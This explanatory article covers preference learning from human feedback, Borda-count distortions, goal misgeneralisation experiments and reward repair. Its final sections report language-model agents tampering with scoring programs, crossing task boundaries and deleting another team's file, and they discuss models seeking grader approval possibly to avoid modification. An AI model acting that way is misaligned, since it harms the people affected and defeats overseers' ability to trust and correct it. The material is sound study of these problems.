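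Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan proposed a scheme that rewards labellers with influence. Labellers give feedback in turn, and the system gradually gives more weight to the most accurate ones. More rounds help it identify them. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that the scheme assumes labellers want to change the system's estimate of people's preferences, when they may care only about how the system finally behaves. The scheme also needs a correct answer to measure accuracy against, and there may not be one if labellers want different things.

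### Several people and no single target

Even when labellers are honest, their comparisons may not give a learner a single target. Standard preference learning, as Liu and colleagues describe it, fits one reward function to all the comparisons. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell pointed out that when labellers differ in ways the learner can't see, this acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the total number of times voters prefer it to another option.

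The connection comes from how the learner fits its scores. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. For an answer with score r, this means

σ(r − r₁) + σ(r − r₂) + … = share of wins against answer 1 + share of wins against answer 2 + …,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and r₁, r₂ and so on are the scores of the other answers. An answer with a higher score has a higher total on the left, so it must also have more wins on the right. The scores therefore put the answers in the same order as a Borda count.

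Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 10 points, B at 1 and C at 0. The other 40% value B at 3, C at 2 and A at 0. Everyone always picks the answer they value more.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda total | Fitted score | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.24 | 6.0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 1.55 | 1.8 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |

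The learner ranks B first, then A, then C, although most people prefer A and A is worth much more on average. Nobody in either group has this ranking, and more comparisons of the same kind only make the learner more confident in it. If nobody had compared C with anything, the learner would have ranked A above B, so the result depends on which other answers are in the data.

Repeated comparisons of the same pair could reveal the problem, but most datasets don't include them. The fitted scores predict that about 42% of people will prefer A to B, while 60% actually do.

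A Borda count also gives people reasons to lie about their preferences, as Kleine Buening and colleagues mention. If the larger group pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8, C's would rise to 1.0, and A would win with 1.2. This lie would raise the average value of the result, but the same tactic works just as well for a group whose favourite is bad for everyone else.

A learner that records who gave each answer can separate the two groups, and more comparisons then help it find what each group wants. It still needs a rule for combining their goals. A system that maximises average value should choose A, while one that maximises value for the worst-off group should choose B, because A is worth nothing to the smaller group. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labellers can manipulate existing methods of both kinds. The comparisons can't determine which rule is right, so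 somebody has to choose one before the learner has a target.

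## What trained reward models and agents have learned

Experiments with trained systems can show which rival goals the systems learn and how well varied evidence prevents this. Most of these experiments use simulated people or a reward that programmers wrote, so the researchers know the intended goal and can check the result against it.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the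 end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and running to the right earned the same points in every training level, so even that many levels could not separate the two goals. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

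When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. Both results fit the condition that episodes must be varied. At the 2% rate, a learner that strictly eliminated rival goals would need about 228 levels to have a 99% chance of seeing one with a moved coin, because 0.98²²⁸ is about 0.01.

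But trained agents don't eliminate rivals so strictly. In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go there. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner, so going to the exact corner often failed. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, probably because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese, so training did little to discourage this.

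Another experiment tested how an agent ranks goals that fit its training equally well. The researchers trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the ranking came from the network and the training method. If the designers had wanted it to seek lines, it would have ranked the wrong goal first.

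A rival goal can also be a step towards the intended one. In one game, an agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent gets more frequent feedback on it.

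*CoinRun* also describes an agent that kept training, without rewards, in levels where the coin had been moved. Unlike the standard agent, it went back for coins it had passed. It could learn from these levels that the two goals sometimes require different actions, but not which goal the designers intended. Its preference for the coin must therefore have come from assumptions built into the method.

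### Disagreement on new inputs

Systems trained on the same data can learn different goals. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose its moves and another that estimated how many points to expect in each situation. The estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level and hardly changed when a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, although the estimates were highest just before it. Apparently, the first part had learned "go right" and the second "reach the wall", and both goals fitted the training levels.

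Reward models can differ for the same reason, because their training comparisons leave open how to score unfamiliar behaviour. Some developers therefore train several reward models from different random starting points and ask people about the pairs on which the models disagree most. This can expose a rival that only some of the models have learned. Agreement between the models doesn't show that they are right, though, since they may all have learned the same rival.

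*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested this method with five reward models in a small grid world where a robot has to water tomatoes. The true reward gives points only the first time the robot visits each tomato, so a simulated judge preferred runs that visited more tomatoes. After about 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward gave points every time the robot entered a tomato square, and the robot stayed at one tomato to collect them. Too few comparisons had distinguished visiting every tomato from being at a tomato. Later comparisons sometimes corrected the mistake and sometimes brought it back, so performance rose and fell.

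Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to another. Random noise only slows a learner down, but if people want different things, there is no single goal for it to find. The rate at which two annotators agree doesn't distinguish these cases. If everyone slightly prefers answer A and picks it 73% of the time, two annotators will make the same choice in 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%, of cases. Two annotators chosen at random will also agree about 61% of the time if 73% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B.

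Asking the same people again, after they had forgotten their first answers, would distinguish the two cases. They would repeat their answers about 61% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

### Combining four kinds of feedback

A learner can get more varied evidence by using several kinds of feedback. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) combined demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops (when a supervisor halts the agent). They searched for one reward function that explains all the feedback, using a separate model of how a person produces each kind. For example, they assumed that a supervisor is more likely to stop the agent as its mistakes accumulate.

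The researchers simulated all the feedback. In three grid worlds, the learner received one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. Each kind of feedback left the learner uncertain about different things. The demonstration showed which squares were good along one route but little about the other squares. Comparisons covered more of the grid but could lead the learner to overrate squares that the agent often passed through. Ratings identified the destination, and stops mainly showed what to avoid.

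The researchers trained an agent on each learned reward and scored its behaviour under the true reward, on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for roughly the best possible. Agents trained on rewards learned from all four kinds of feedback averaged 100, 100 and 95 over ten runs in the three grid worlds. No single kind of feedback scored as high in any of the three. In the grid with a trap, where the combination scored 95, comparisons alone scored 78 and demonstrations alone 47. But in the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone scored 116 and the combination 94.

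The combination also included more total feedback than any single kind. When Baur and colleagues held the total constant, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the three games they tested. But in the small grid worlds, using only one informative kind often worked better than dividing the same amount of feedback among several. A new kind of feedback helps most when it distinguishes between goals that the existing feedback doesn't.

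The agent also did better when the reward model learned from all the kinds of feedback jointly. In the grid with a cliff, joint learning scored 100, but the agent scored only 55 when the researchers trained a reward model on each kind separately and averaged the results. Separately trained models can put the same behaviour on different scales, so averaging them combines numbers that aren't comparable.

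The researchers then kept the learned rewards fixed, changed the environments and trained new agents. They made actions in two of the grids less reliable, changed the proportions of a swinging pendulum, and increased the gravity and wind in Lunar Lander. In the grids and with the pendulum, agents trained on the reward from all four kinds of evidence lost less of their performance than agents trained on rewards from most single kinds, and less than agents that imitated the demonstrations. In Lunar Lander, imitation did very badly, while the rewards from demonstrations and from all four kinds held up better. These changes alter how actions work but add no new options, so they are a milder test than, for example, giving an office robot access to a shredder.

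Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner's model of the person is wrong. They made the simulated people's comparisons and demonstrations more error-prone than the learner assumed, added noise to the ratings, or changed how readily the supervisor stopped the agent. The table shows average scores in the grid with a cliff.

| Corrupted feedback | That kind alone, before corruption | That kind alone, after corruption | All four kinds, with this one corrupted |
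|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 | 47 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 | 15 | 38 |
| Ratings | 41 | 30 | 100 |
| Stops | 84 | 29 | 100 |

The other kinds of feedback made up for corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for a corrupted demonstration. Corrupting all four at once gave a score of 43, about as bad as corrupting the demonstration alone. With unlimited evidence of one kind, assuming the wrong noise level changes only the scale of the inferred reward. With several kinds, it also changes how much each kind counts, so a learner that trusts a poor demonstration too much may override better evidence.

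Corrupted feedback also contains less information, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the learner's wrong assumptions. Most of the corruption was random, and people who all make the same mistake could do more harm. Baur and colleagues leave tests with real human feedback to future work.

### Repairing a faulty reward

A designer can often write a reward that is roughly right. In a traffic simulation where the true reward was for short journeys, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started with a reward for high average speed. Self-driving cars trained on it blocked a slip road so that the cars already on the motorway could go faster. In another task, a reward for managing a diabetic patient's insulin put low costs ahead of the patient's health.

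One method keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction to add to it. In each round, a judge compares the behaviour that the current reward produces with that of a reference policy, such as a program that imitates human drivers. If the judge prefers the reference, the learner could raise the reward for the reference's behaviour or lower it for the other behaviour. It favours lowering, because designers more often reward something harmful by accident than forget to reward something good.

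The designer's reward works like a plausibility ranking, and the comparisons remove the wrong goals at the top. Suppose a robot can go to any of 100 places. The designer's reward ranks a bad place first and the best place second, while the reference policy goes to a mediocre place. One comparison between the bad place and the mediocre one demotes the bad one, and the robot then goes to the best. If the learner compared random pairs of places, only one pair in 50 would include the bad place, so it would need 50 comparisons on average.

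The researchers tested the method on traffic, insulin, pandemic restrictions and the tomato world, with three runs of each. After two rounds, it matched the best alternative they tried on traffic and did better than all of them on the other three tasks. Two rounds took 722 comparisons for traffic and tomatoes, about 3,000 for insulin and about 12,500 for the pandemic task. A simulated judge made all the comparisons using a Bradley–Terry formula that the learner also assumed, so the experiments mainly test whether the comparisons separate the rivals.

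The method can stop too early if every comparison involves the reference. Suppose the place ranked second is better than the reference's choice but not the best. An error-free judge prefers it to that choice. This preference agrees with the current reward, so the learner has no reason to look further. The researchers guarantee only that, under several assumptions including error-free judgements, once the agent's behaviour stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference.

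In the insulin task, training an agent on the repaired reward for much longer eventually made its behaviour worse. The errors left in that reward had done little harm when the agent was less optimised for it.

### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A learner can also choose its questions by working out what earlier evidence left open. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee. The person carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but mostly ignores how close it gets to people. A standard learner treats both behaviors as evidence of what the person wants, so it may conclude that distance from people doesn't matter and then use its first questions to correct that mistake.

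The robot first identifies which features it learned poorly from the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about people, and assumes that objects such as an apple on the table probably don't matter. It then asks the person to compare two movements, chosen to reduce its remaining uncertainty the most. This improves both the robot's prior ranking of possible goals and how well its evidence distinguishes between them.

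In simulations with a robot arm, the demonstrations neglected one or two of four relevant features. The method achieved 13.0% more reward on average than standard question selection after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one case with two neglected features. When the robot misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded useful evidence and started at a disadvantage.

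The researchers also tested the method with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. The new prior improved the learned rewards, and so did explaining which feature the robot was unsure about. Using both helped more than their separate effects would suggest. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The researchers told participants the robot's goal and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well the method would discover people's own goals.

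An explanation can focus attention too narrowly on one feature. In simulations with one neglected feature, rewards learned from questions with explanations improved at first and then got worse. The answers showed how the person felt about that feature, but not how to balance it against the others. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the feature the robot had mentioned.

### How often current agents cheat

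The agents in these experiments were small, but current language models also find unintended ways to complete tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating included tampering with the scoring program and crossing boundaries set for the task. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

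The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined cheated on cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that checked for actions that broke the rules or went beyond the task may have missed some. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks how developers train a model strongly affects how often it cheats, and that capability alone doesn't explain the differences.

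*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents in everyday use. A language model sorted the complaints into overlapping categories. About 43% involved agents doing more than the user had asked, and 6% involved reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people rarely post about tasks that went well, so these figures don't show how often agents misbehave.

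### Why a cheating rate doesn't identify a goal

A model's cheating rate depends on its instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. The rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, though four models cheated more after a warning. The models may have followed the rules more carefully, or avoided actions that the prompt said would fail. The prompt didn't retrain them, so the drop doesn't show that they had acquired a better goal.

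Two models with different goals can also cheat at the same rate. Suppose one model pursues the intended goal but cheats in 2% of test tasks because it misunderstands the rules. Another does whatever will pass the checks, but it also cheats in only 2% of test tasks because the rest have no shortcut that would pass. If both are then used where 40% of tasks have such shortcuts, the first will still cheat 2% of the time and the second 40%. Running more test tasks of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 2% rate, but it wouldn't show which goal a model has.

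A high rate is also ambiguous. The agent that deleted another team's file may have ignored that team's interests to finish its task, or it may just not have checked who was using the file.

Tests reveal more about a model's goal when they include situations in which the possible goals lead to different behaviour. After several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added a task that cannot be completed within the rules. A model that will do anything to finish has to break the rules, while a model that respects them can report that it is stuck.

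Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model is pursuing the grader's approval rather than the goal its designers intended. Ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the difference while the grader rewards what the designers intended. The researchers therefore train the model on invented documents that change what it believes the grader rewards. If its behaviour changes to match, that is evidence that it was pursuing approval. OpenAI points out that such a model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. Distinguishing these motives would require situations in which approval no longer protects the other goal.
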